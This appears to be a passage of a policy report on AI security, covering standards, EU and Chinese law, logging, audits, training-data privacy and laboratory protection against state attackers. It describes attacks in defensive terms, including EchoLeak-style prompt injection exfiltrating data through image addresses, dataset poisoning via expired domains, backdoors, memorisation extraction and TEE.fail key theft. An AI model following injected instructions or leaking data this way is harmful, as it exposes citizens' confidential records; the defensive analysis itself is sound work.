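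National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Adoption didn't make the standard law. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but even the requirements bind only organisations that claim to meet the standard or have promised to in a contract. The ministry can therefore make the requirements binding fairly quickly by writing the "shall" provisions into its contract with the supplier. ETSI has also published a companion document on assessing whether a system conforms.

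### The AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include safety components in critical infrastructure and software that screens job applicants.

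These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. In July, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected.

An assistant that summarises letters probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 15 would not cover it even in 2028. Article 15 probably would cover the same assistant if officials used it to rank job applicants or assess benefit claims. The text that strangers send it would be just as dangerous in both cases, but the Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, not by how much access they give an attacker.

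Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models against attacks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and the machines that hold them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

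A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter name the attackers they intend to keep out and choose measures to match, an approach similar to RAND's security levels. The chapter exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for theft but not for sabotage, because people may rely on a model even if it isn't worth stealing.

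Signing the code doesn't prove that a developer has obeyed the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, says that only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. EN 304 223 is not one of these harmonised standards, so a company that meets it must still show separately that it complies with Article 15.

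### China

Generative AI services for the Chinese public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for these services. It is formally voluntary, but developers can hardly ignore it because officials use such standards in the compulsory review.

The 2024 technical document that preceded it sets unusually exact requirements. Testers must ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. An auditor can check whether a model meets these thresholds, which isn't possible with a requirement for an "appropriate" level of security. However, the thresholds mostly measure whether the model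 produces forbidden content, including political content, and a model with a backdoor could meet them all.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

### Who has to do what

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Issuer and document | Date | Addressee | Legal force | Main demands |
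|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, attack taxonomy | March 2025; draft successor November 2026 | Anyone who builds or uses AI | None | None; it names attacks and countermeasures |
| NIST, AI profile | Draft, December 2025 | Any organisation | Voluntary | Apply the Cybersecurity Framework to AI |
| NIST, AI overlays | Concept August 2025; outline January 2026 | AI users and developers | None yet; the underlying catalogue binds federal agencies | Choose controls to suit the type of AI |
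| NSA and partners, deployment guidance | April 2024 | Organisations that host AI built by others | Voluntary | Secure the environment, protect the system continuously, maintain it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, incident practices | October 2026 | Those training or evaluating capable agents | Voluntary | Prepare, detect, respond, recover, report |
| UK government, code of practice | January 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary | 13 principles |
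| ETSI, EN 304 223 | December 2025 | The AI supply chain | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | The same 13 principles, with a method of assessment |
| EU, AI Act, Article 15 | Applies December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding | Resist tampering, poisoning and adversarial inputs |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Binding | Test, report serious incidents, protect the model |
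| EU, code of practice | July 2025 | Developers that sign it | Voluntary | Set a security goal and meet it |
| China, GB/T 45654 | In force November 2025 | Public generative AI services | Recommended, but used in a compulsory review | Screen training data, test answers |

### One control in practice

Under the twelfth principle of the British code, which ETSI took over, whoever operates an AI system shall "log system and user actions" to help with compliance, investigations and repairs. The ministry still has to decide what to record. SP 800-53 gives more detail. Each record should show what happened, when and where it happened, what caused it, how it ended and who or what was involved. For the email assistant, that could mean the following:

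1. Give every request a number, and record the official who made it, the time, and the versions of the model and its standing instructions.
2. List every email and document that entered the prompt, with a checksum for each.
3. Record each action the model asked for, such as a file search, and whether the surrounding software allowed it.
4. Record every link and image address in the answers, because EchoLeak sent data out through an image address.
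5. Copy the records to a separate system that the assistant can't alter.
6. Plant a harmless test email every month and measure how long the security team takes to notice it.

If an outsider then tries an attack like EchoLeak, an investigator can search for the malicious email, find every request that included it, see which files the assistant retrieved and read the addresses the data went to. If the ministry had skipped the second step, she might know that data had leaked but not which email was responsible.

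A log containing full prompts and answers becomes another copy of the ministry's secrets, which is a bigger problem than the storage it needs. If 5,000 officials each make 40 requests a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, the log grows by 4 gigabytes a day, or about 720 gigabytes in six months, the AI Act's minimum retention period for the logs of high-risk systems. Storing only references and checksums reduces the risk of exposing secrets, but then the investigator can't read an email that somebody has since deleted. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of emails from outside the ministry and only references to internal files.

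### What can an auditor check?

Some demands are easy to test, while others leave an auditor with little but paperwork.

| Demand | What the auditor can do | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of models | Compare it with network traffic and invoices | The list is complete, or nearly so |
| Log actions | Make a test request and look for the record | Logging works |
| Be able to restore a safe version | Watch the staff do it | Recovery works |
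| Limit permissions | Attempt forbidden actions | The software blocks those actions |
| Resist prompt injection | Attack the assistant | Those attacks failed |
| Prevent data poisoning | Review data sources and access records | Staff followed a procedure |
| Keep backdoors out | Check file origins, run scanners | Nobody found one |

Opacity matters most in the last three rows. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the law partly on the ground that it is often impossible to tell why an AI system made a decision. The same problem makes the law hard to enforce, because an auditor who can't interpret a model's weights has to assess whether its developer worked carefully. This may be why the first harmonised standard to appear covers quality management, where an auditor can inspect documents.

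Attacking a model gives some direct evidence of its security, but less than it seems to. Even 300 failed attacks in a row would show little about attacks of a different kind, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences can do badly once attackers adapt.

The auditor can get a firmer answer by replacing the model with a short program that requests every file in the archive and tries to send each one to an outside address. She then checks which of these actions the surrounding software allows. This test shows roughly the worst that a hijacked assistant could do, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. None of the standards seems to make it the central test, though it follows directly from the NCSC's advice to design for an attacker who controls the assistant's tools.

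The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted want better audits. They ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance and specifications for top-level attack testing second in cost-effectiveness. Irregular, which employs several of the paper's authors, sells auditing and attack testing, so RAND asked independent reviewers to check the recommendations for bias.

### How quickly do standards age?

The 2025 NIST taxonomy covers the security of agents in less than a page. Twenty months later, NIST (2026) released a draft successor focused on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025, but the standard's reading list still cited the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, which NIST had replaced nine months earlier. The standard does not define "agent" or "prompt injection", although its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk.

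Broad principles last longer. The ministry will still need to monitor its assistant in ten years, whatever the assistant has become. But a principle such as "monitor the system's behaviour" has lasted partly because it leaves the difficult decisions to the reader. Standards bodies could keep the principles fixed and put the test methods in a shorter document that they revise every few months. ETSI has divided its own material in roughly this way, but revises it less often.

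Certificates also become outdated, because an audit of one version of a closed model shows little about how the next version responds to attacks. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its permissions change would be sensible even without the proof.

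### Do standards reduce incidents?

No published study seems to show that any of these AI standards has reduced incidents. Most are too new, and an effect would be hard to detect. Suppose 2 percent of organisations have a serious AI security incident each year and a standard halves this. A researcher would need to follow about 2,300 organisations that use the standard and 2,300 that don't for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Both groups would also need to report incidents equally well. An organisation that starts logging properly will discover incidents it used to miss, so the standard could appear to increase incidents.

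The closest evidence on whether AI security standards work comes from ordinary cybersecurity. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92 percent fewer claims on cyber insurance. Firms that seek certification are probably more careful anyway, so the scheme is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It also covers measures such as software updates and passwords, which auditors can check and which are known to stop common attacks. This is a good reason to expect benefits from similar parts of AI standards, but it is little help in judging whether requirements to prevent poisoning or backdoors would work.

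### Should the rules be binding?

The best argument for binding rules is that the people who suffer from poor security often have no say in it. If the ministry's assistant leaks a citizen's medical file, the citizen bears much of the harm, but she didn't choose the supplier or the safeguards. Buyers can't easily judge security, so a careful supplier may lose business to a cheaper one. Organisations have had voluntary advice on basic security for decades, yet attackers in 2026 were still getting in through forgotten access keys.

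Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Her criticism covers far more than security, but the delays support part of it. Legislators set binding duties before anyone had agreed how companies could show they met them. In that position, a small firm may spend its money on lawyers instead of engineers. Companies may also do only what an outdated rule requires.

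These objections are strongest against duties like Article 15's, which require resistance to attacks that nobody yet knows how to stop reliably. They are much weaker against duties to keep an inventory, log what an assistant does, limit its permissions and report serious incidents. These duties are fairly cheap to meet, change slowly and leave little room for dispute about compliance. Governments could make them binding now, starting with their own agencies and suppliers, and keep advice on the models themselves voluntary until better tests exist. Compulsory incident reports would also give researchers the data they need to find out which controls work.

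## How can the data behind AI systems be protected?

Suppose a citizen writes to a ministry to support a disability claim and describes her illness. The ministry files the letter, perhaps trains a model on it, and lets its AI assistant search it. Parts of the letter then end up in prompts, answers and logs, and she may later ask the ministry to delete everything.

The main official guidance on protecting such a record is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends ten measures. The table matches nine to the stages of the letter's life, and the tenth, regular risk assessment, applies throughout.

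| Stage | Main threat | Measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | False or altered records | Provenance tracking, digital signatures | A signed record can still be false |
| Training | The model memorises the letter | Masking, differential privacy | Context can identify her; the model gets less accurate |
| Storage | Theft or alteration | Encryption, hashes, certified storage | Anyone with a valid login |
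| Prompt | The wrong official, or the machine's operator, reads it | Access controls, trusted infrastructure | Permissions that are too broad; physical attacks |
| Answer | Private details spread | Label the answer like its inputs | Labels don't stop a prompt injection |
| Log | A second copy of the secrets | Encryption, access controls | How long to keep it |
| Deletion | Copies survive | Secure erasure of drives | Backups and model weights |

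There seems to be no newer edition of the AI data security guidance. *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025), a page from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), is still dated 23 May 2025. The closest thing to an update is a guide to AI supply chains that agencies from eight countries revised in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which include new advice to quarantine outside data and test it before use.

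### Collecting less

The ministry can avoid many of these problems by not collecting the data. If it legally needs to know only whether the woman can work, a doctor's certificate may be enough and she need not name her illness. The same principle, data minimisation, applies to training. A model that sorts letters by subject doesn't need data on who wrote them.

The guidance suggests masking, which replaces real details with realistic false ones. But removing her name may not hide her. Suppose the country has 10 million people and the letter still reveals her sex, her year of birth (one of 80), her occupation (one of 500) and her town (one of 500). If these are independent and evenly spread, the expected number of people who match is

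10,000,000 / (2 × 80 × 500 × 500) = 0.25,

so she is probably the only one. The ministry could also mask her town and occupation, though a model meant to spot regional patterns in claims would then have little to learn from.

### What a signature proves

A hash is a checksum meant to resist tampering. Take a toy version for four-digit payments that multiplies each digit by its position and adds the results. A payment of 4471 gives

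4×1 + 4×2 + 7×3 + 1×4 = 37.

If someone changes the payment to 4417, the hash changes from 37 to 43, which reveals the tampering. This toy hash function is easy to fool because 1009 also gives 37. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature prevents this because the ministry's archive signs the hash with its secret key, and an attacker without that key can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. Signatures work equally well for datasets and model weights. The NSA and its partners want organisations to sign the original data and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision.

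A valid signature, like any checksum, shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, not that it was free of errors or tampering at the time. If a clerk typed 4417 by mistake, or an intruder altered the payment the day before, the archive would sign the wrong number and every later check would pass. NCSC-NZ's March 2026 guide, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, warns that these checks don't cover changes made before publication. LiteLLM's users had this problem in October 2026, when the project's own release system signed a malicious version.

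Provenance tracking documents where each record came from and who has changed it. The 2025 guidance recommends keeping this history in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. An investigator who finds one bad record can use the ledger to look for others from the same source. However, the history is unreliable if the first entry is false.

Hashes are particularly useful for datasets that are lists of web links. A page's domain may expire after the list's author has checked the page, and whoever buys the domain can change what later users download. According to the guidance, an attacker could poison one large image dataset this way for as little as $60. A hash for each item exposes such changes if the person downloading it checks the hash. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised, but a supplier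 could honestly certify this without having checked the data.

### What a model remembers

Training can store parts of a document in a model's weights, and a suitable prompt may retrieve them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial products.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained an open-weight model with 9 billion weights on about 378,000 medical notes from nearly 27,000 American patients. They then prompted it to write notes about particular people. Prompts with only public facts, such as age and occupation, revealed diagnoses hardly better than chance. When the prompts gave the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 96 percent of the answers repeated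 at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's notes.

Some answers also revealed diagnoses. Among answers that mentioned the condition, the model scored 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion at telling patients who had it from those who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were about 0.3 lower for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so most of the model's ability to tell patients apart came from memorised notes rather than guesses based on age and sex.

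This was close to a worst case. The notes contained real names, the model trained on them three times, and it wasn't later trained as an assistant, which might have suppressed some of the copying. Also, over a third of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. Still, a relative or a billing clerk could easily know the details on an appointment reminder.

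A model that reproduces a training text hasn't necessarily memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that every test for memorisation needs a comparison with text the model has never seen. They gave a model with 32 billion weights the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it could supply the next 10 tokens. It succeeded on about 7.5 percent of passages from its training data and on 1.8 percent of comparable new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

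The same correction matters for names. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on German hospital discharge reports. They then gave it the text before a name, plus the name's first letter. The model produced 4,453 different names that occurred somewhere in the reports, but it had produced 3,974 before it had seen any of the reports. The stronger evidence of memorization is that it put the right name in the right place 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning.

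An attacker may also want to know only whether a letter was in the training data. Finding this out is called membership inference. If the ministry trained its model on disability claims, learning that the woman's letter was in the data reveals that she made a claim. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports scores below 0.7 on the same scale for models pre-trained on web text, even with one of the strongest known attacks. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found that another attack's small advantage shrank as models got larger. But *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports 0.77 for a model with 70 billion weights in a test on clinical notes. Fine-tuning probably carries more risk than pre-training because the dataset is small and the model often sees each record several times.

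A model also has no access controls on what it has memorized, so anyone allowed to query it may be able to extract the letter. If officials need facts from individual letters, the ministry should keep the letters out of the training data and let the assistant look them up instead. The ministry can then check who is asking and can delete a letter later.

### Differential privacy

If the ministry does have to train on letters, differential privacy can limit how much the model reveals about any one of them. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

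P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ, a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. To achieve this, the training software caps how far each record can move the model's weights and adds enough random noise to hide any single record's influence.

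Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the woman's letter was in the training data. Ignoring δ, this is the most that studying the model could raise that estimate:

| ε | Largest factor | 50 percent rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73 percent |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88 percent |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97 percent |

The attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* identified 12 percent of a smaller model's training notes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other notes. If the model were trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, no attack with that false alarm rate could identify more than 2.7 percent. At ε = 8, the mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection, though real attacks usually identify far fewer notes than it allows.

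Buyers should also ask what counts as one record. Patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had 14 notes each on average. If ε is 1 for a single note, it is 14 for all the notes of a patient with 14 notes, and the factor is about 1.2 million. A guarantee for each person rather than each record is much more useful to a citizen who writes often, but it requires more noise.

That noise makes the model less accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with the older GPT-2 and with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Each score is the average percentage of factual statements in a model's answers that are correct.

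| Set of topics | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Pretraining | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma's scores are about a fifth lower than Gemma's. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because the two models probably differ in other ways too. Both are also very small by current standards, so the table doesn't show how much differential privacy would lower a leading model's scores.

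The ministry could fine-tune a public model on its letters and apply differential privacy only at that stage. VaultGemma's developers warn that this leaves the original training data unprotected and can create "a false sense of security". That may be acceptable for the ministry, since its letters aren't in the original data. On the hospital reports, Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning with differential privacy cut one measure of leaked names by over 60 percent, more than any other remedy they tried. But training was unstable, and results varied a lot between runs. Methods that trained the finished model to withhold names were more consistent, but they have no mathematical guarantee.

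### Keeping data secret while a model uses it

Encryption protects the letter if somebody steals a drive. Before a model can read the letter, though, a computer normally has to decrypt it, and whoever controls that computer can then read it too. This is a problem for a ministry that rents machines from a cloud company. Confidential computing is meant to solve it:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't read.
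2. It calculates a hash of the code loaded there and signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. The ministry's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
4. If both are in order, the server releases the key to the letters, and the approved program decrypts them inside the protected area.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security tasks. Like a signature, attestation identifies the program that is running but doesn't show whether it is safe. An approved assistant can still follow a prompt injection and reveal a confidential letter in its answer.

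The hardware also has gaps. Jain and colleagues explain that current AI chips encrypt data moving between the processor and the chip but not in the chip's own memory, where only access rules protect it. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Each machine that handles the data also has to support the protection, and they cite delays of roughly 10 to 20 percent. They say most companies therefore run their models without it.

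In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on this kind of protection. With access to a server and fairly cheap equipment, they watched the traffic between processor and memory and recovered secret keys from systems that relied on Intel's and AMD's protections. In some cases, these included the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the ministry's server would then send that machine the key to the letters.

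Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attacks they designed the product to stop. This is a fair answer to a customer who worries about hackers or other tenants of the same cloud. It is much less reassuring to one who distrusts the cloud company, whose staff can open the server. Confidential computing is still worth having, but the ministry also needs to know who has physical access to the servers.

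### Who may see the letter

The assistant finds letters through an index, a searchable copy of the ministry's files. The software that builds the index usually has permission to read everything, so a separate control must stop a tax official from finding a disability claim. The safest design uses ordinary code to check the official's permissions before any passage enters the prompt, instead of telling the model to keep some letters secret.

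The index must also keep up with changes in who has access. An official who leaves the disability office on Monday shouldn't be able to search its letters on Tuesday. Even a perfect check can't help if the permissions were too broad to begin with. A folder open to every employee may have done little harm for years because nobody knew it was there, but an assistant will find it in seconds. Before launch, the ministry could log in as an ordinary employee, search for a few common diagnoses and see what comes up.

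The NSA and its partners say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the assistant summarises nine public reports and the woman's letter, the summary becomes as confidential as the letter, even if nothing in it comes from her. This rule is cautious, and some officials will surely find ways around it. But the alternative is to work out which passages influenced the answer, and nobody can do that reliably with a black-box model. Leaving the letter out of the prompt unless the question is about her claim would avoid the problem.

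If an outside supplier runs the model, a ministry that includes a letter in a prompt sends that letter to the supplier. NCSC-NZ suggests contracts that restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training and give the customer a right to audit. An honest supplier will follow these terms, but they don't protect the data from someone who breaks into the supplier's systems.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

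Security staff want to keep logs for a long time because intruders often go unnoticed. Google discovered Linwei Ding's first uploads 19 months after he made them, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost that evidence. But European privacy rules generally forbid organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and people can often demand its deletion. Courts can also stop companies from deleting data. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT answers that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright case.

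The ministry can ease the conflict by deleting different parts of the log at different times. Investigators most need to know who asked, when, and which files the assistant opened, so the ministry could keep those records for two or three years. It could delete any full text after six months unless an investigation is under way.

Storing a hash in place of a name or identity number does not make the long-lived part anonymous. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can find the right one within a second. The ministry should use a keyed hash, because nobody can test guesses against it without the secret key.

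The 2025 guidance contains a version of the same conflict, because it recommends a ledger that nobody can alter but accepts that organisations may need to delete older material. The ministry can do both if it keeps only reference numbers and keyed hashes in the ledger and stores the letters elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each citizen. When the woman asks for deletion, the ministry destroys her key. Nobody can then read her letters, even on old backups, unless someone has copied the key or saved the decrypted text.

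The guidance's advice on secure deletion covers drives, but not how to remove a letter from a model's weights. Developers can try machine unlearning, further training meant to remove specific information from a model. Szep and colleagues found that it reduced leaks of names, but fewer leaks in a test don't prove that the information is gone. The only sure method is to train the model again without the letter. If the ministry fine-tunes a new version every few months anyway, it can leave her letter out of the next one and destroy the old weights. If it has already published those weights, it can't destroy the copies other people have made.

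## What would protect AI laboratories from a state attacker?

To protect its model weights from a top-priority operation by a strong state, a laboratory would probably have to move its best models onto a network with no outside connection and accept help from its own government. No leading laboratory is known to have done this, and the laboratories' public promises fall well short of it.

### Five levels

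RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the measures of the one below.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Install software updates promptly |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Require a second person's approval for access to the weights |
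| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Use confidential computing, so that a server's operator can't read the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolate the network and physically cap the data that leaves it |

RAND defines its security levels (SLs) by which attackers a laboratory should be able to keep out, so a laboratory can't prove that it has reached a level by completing a checklist. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that the SL1 attacker has up to $1,000 and several days, the SL2 attacker up to $10,000 and several weeks, and the SL5 attacker up to $1 billion and several years.

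Gekker and colleagues estimate that laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies.

### What laboratories have promised

None of the three leading American developers seems to have promised SL5. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will, on its own, at least maintain its current protections, called ASL-3, and fund ambitious security research. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 once AI can automate the work of top research teams, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally. According to the version history published by Anthropic (2026), sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state have been excluded from the threats ASL-3 covers since May 2025, so an engineer recruited by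 a foreign intelligence service would be outside its scope.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older, stricter policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument while rivals have similar models, because a state could steal from the least secure of them. It fails if one company is far ahead, and Anthropic does promise to delay its models if necessary when it has a clear lead.

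Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems. The company thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the hardening may come months after the models that most need it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), as revised in April, sets a standard called "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, describes this as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This improves on the plan that Nevo criticised a year earlier in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. That plan went no further than SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties.

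OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical" capability. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

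### What they seem to achieve

Outsiders have only rough estimates of how secure the laboratories are. In *Security*, a talk that probably dates from 2025, the head of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working on the top security level, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind. She stressed that no laboratory had stated this publicly. Her guess is informed, because her group works with laboratory security staff, but outsiders cannot check it and the laboratories may have improved since.

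The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states more firmly that current best practice does not reach SL5, the top level, and probably won't before AI can automate AI research. The incidents of 2026 fit these estimates. A few people in an online chat were able to use Mythos, a restricted model, by guessing where to find it, so its laboratory was probably not ready for an attack by an intelligence service.

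### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out what the top security level, SL5, might require. The first draft is for the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from leading laboratories and government security specialists. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

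Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people who work for years, spend up to $1 billion and have expertise years ahead of anything public. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades.

| Measure | Attack it should stop | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connection | Break-ins over the internet | No web or outside services; work only at approved sites |
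| Enclaves for weights, with a physical cap on outgoing data | Copying the weights after a break-in | Large results must stay inside or shrink |
| Signed code only | Malicious programs running next to the weights | No live experimenting; every change waits for tests |
| Shielded buildings and racks | Eavesdropping on radio signals, sound or power use | No windows, phones or video calls |
| Staff vetting and two-person rules | Spies and bribed employees | Less privacy, slower hiring |
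| Supply-chain checks | Tampered chips, poisoned data | Waiting for hardware and datasets |

A model on such a network can't serve customers, so the draft is mainly for a laboratory whose best models do AI research internally and are worth more there than as a product. The laboratory could presumably still sell weaker models from ordinary data centres.

Inside the isolated network, the weights stay in smaller enclaves with the machines that train, run or study the model. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave. This limit is probably the most valuable measure in the draft, because it slows even an undetected theft. It works only if the weights are much larger than the results researchers need. To stay within the limit, a laboratory could remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

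Chips in an enclave run only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. Elsewhere on the isolated network, AI systems may run unreviewed experiments in confined machines. The signing requirement most hinders interpretability researchers, who need access to the weights and often work by trying one small change after another. An attacker might still combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent this, and chip makers need years to add one.

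Shielding blocks signals that computers give off unintentionally. The racks that hold the weights must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. Laboratories would also have to remove wireless equipment, cameras and microphones from the protected areas.

Staff would be divided into five sensitivity levels and rechecked every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, a rule that might have exposed Linwei Ding. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on the weights. Only people at the top level could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. But everyone who uses the isolated network would have to work in a protected area, so a laboratory would need to clear most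 of its researchers to the top level or provide many escorts. That seems workable for a server room but much less so for an office of several hundred people.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. A company can ask applicants to fill in a form like the one used for American security clearances, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers can legally use. Their draft doesn't settle whether laboratories need the government's help, or how they should screen foreign staff or monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

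Supply-chain checks include testing a sample of AI chips before accepting them, X-raying critical parts and imposing security requirements on suppliers' own suppliers. Incoming data stays in a separate staging area while software scans it for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, and people review what the software flags. According to the draft, the best available detectors are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and nobody knows whether better ones will arrive in time. A laboratory that isolates its network completely could therefore still bring in an attack with its training data.

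### Training one model at two sites

The cap on outgoing data conflicts with a common way of training large models. A laboratory may want to train one model at two sites because neither has enough electricity for all the chips. Each site computes updates to the model's weights and sends them to the other so that both copies stay the same.

An update contains one number for each weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model itself. If a laboratory capped outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, but so would sending each update. If the laboratory raised the cap so that an update could leave in a minute, a thief who had compromised the link could take the whole model just as quickly. Compressing the updates would help, but a thief could compress the weights too.

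Thiergart and colleagues want anything above the cap to travel on encrypted drives. With one delivery a day, the sites could exchange updates only 90 times in a 90-day training run, whereas ordinary training might need tens of thousands of exchanges. In their draft, they suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites synchronise once a day, but they acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under these rules.

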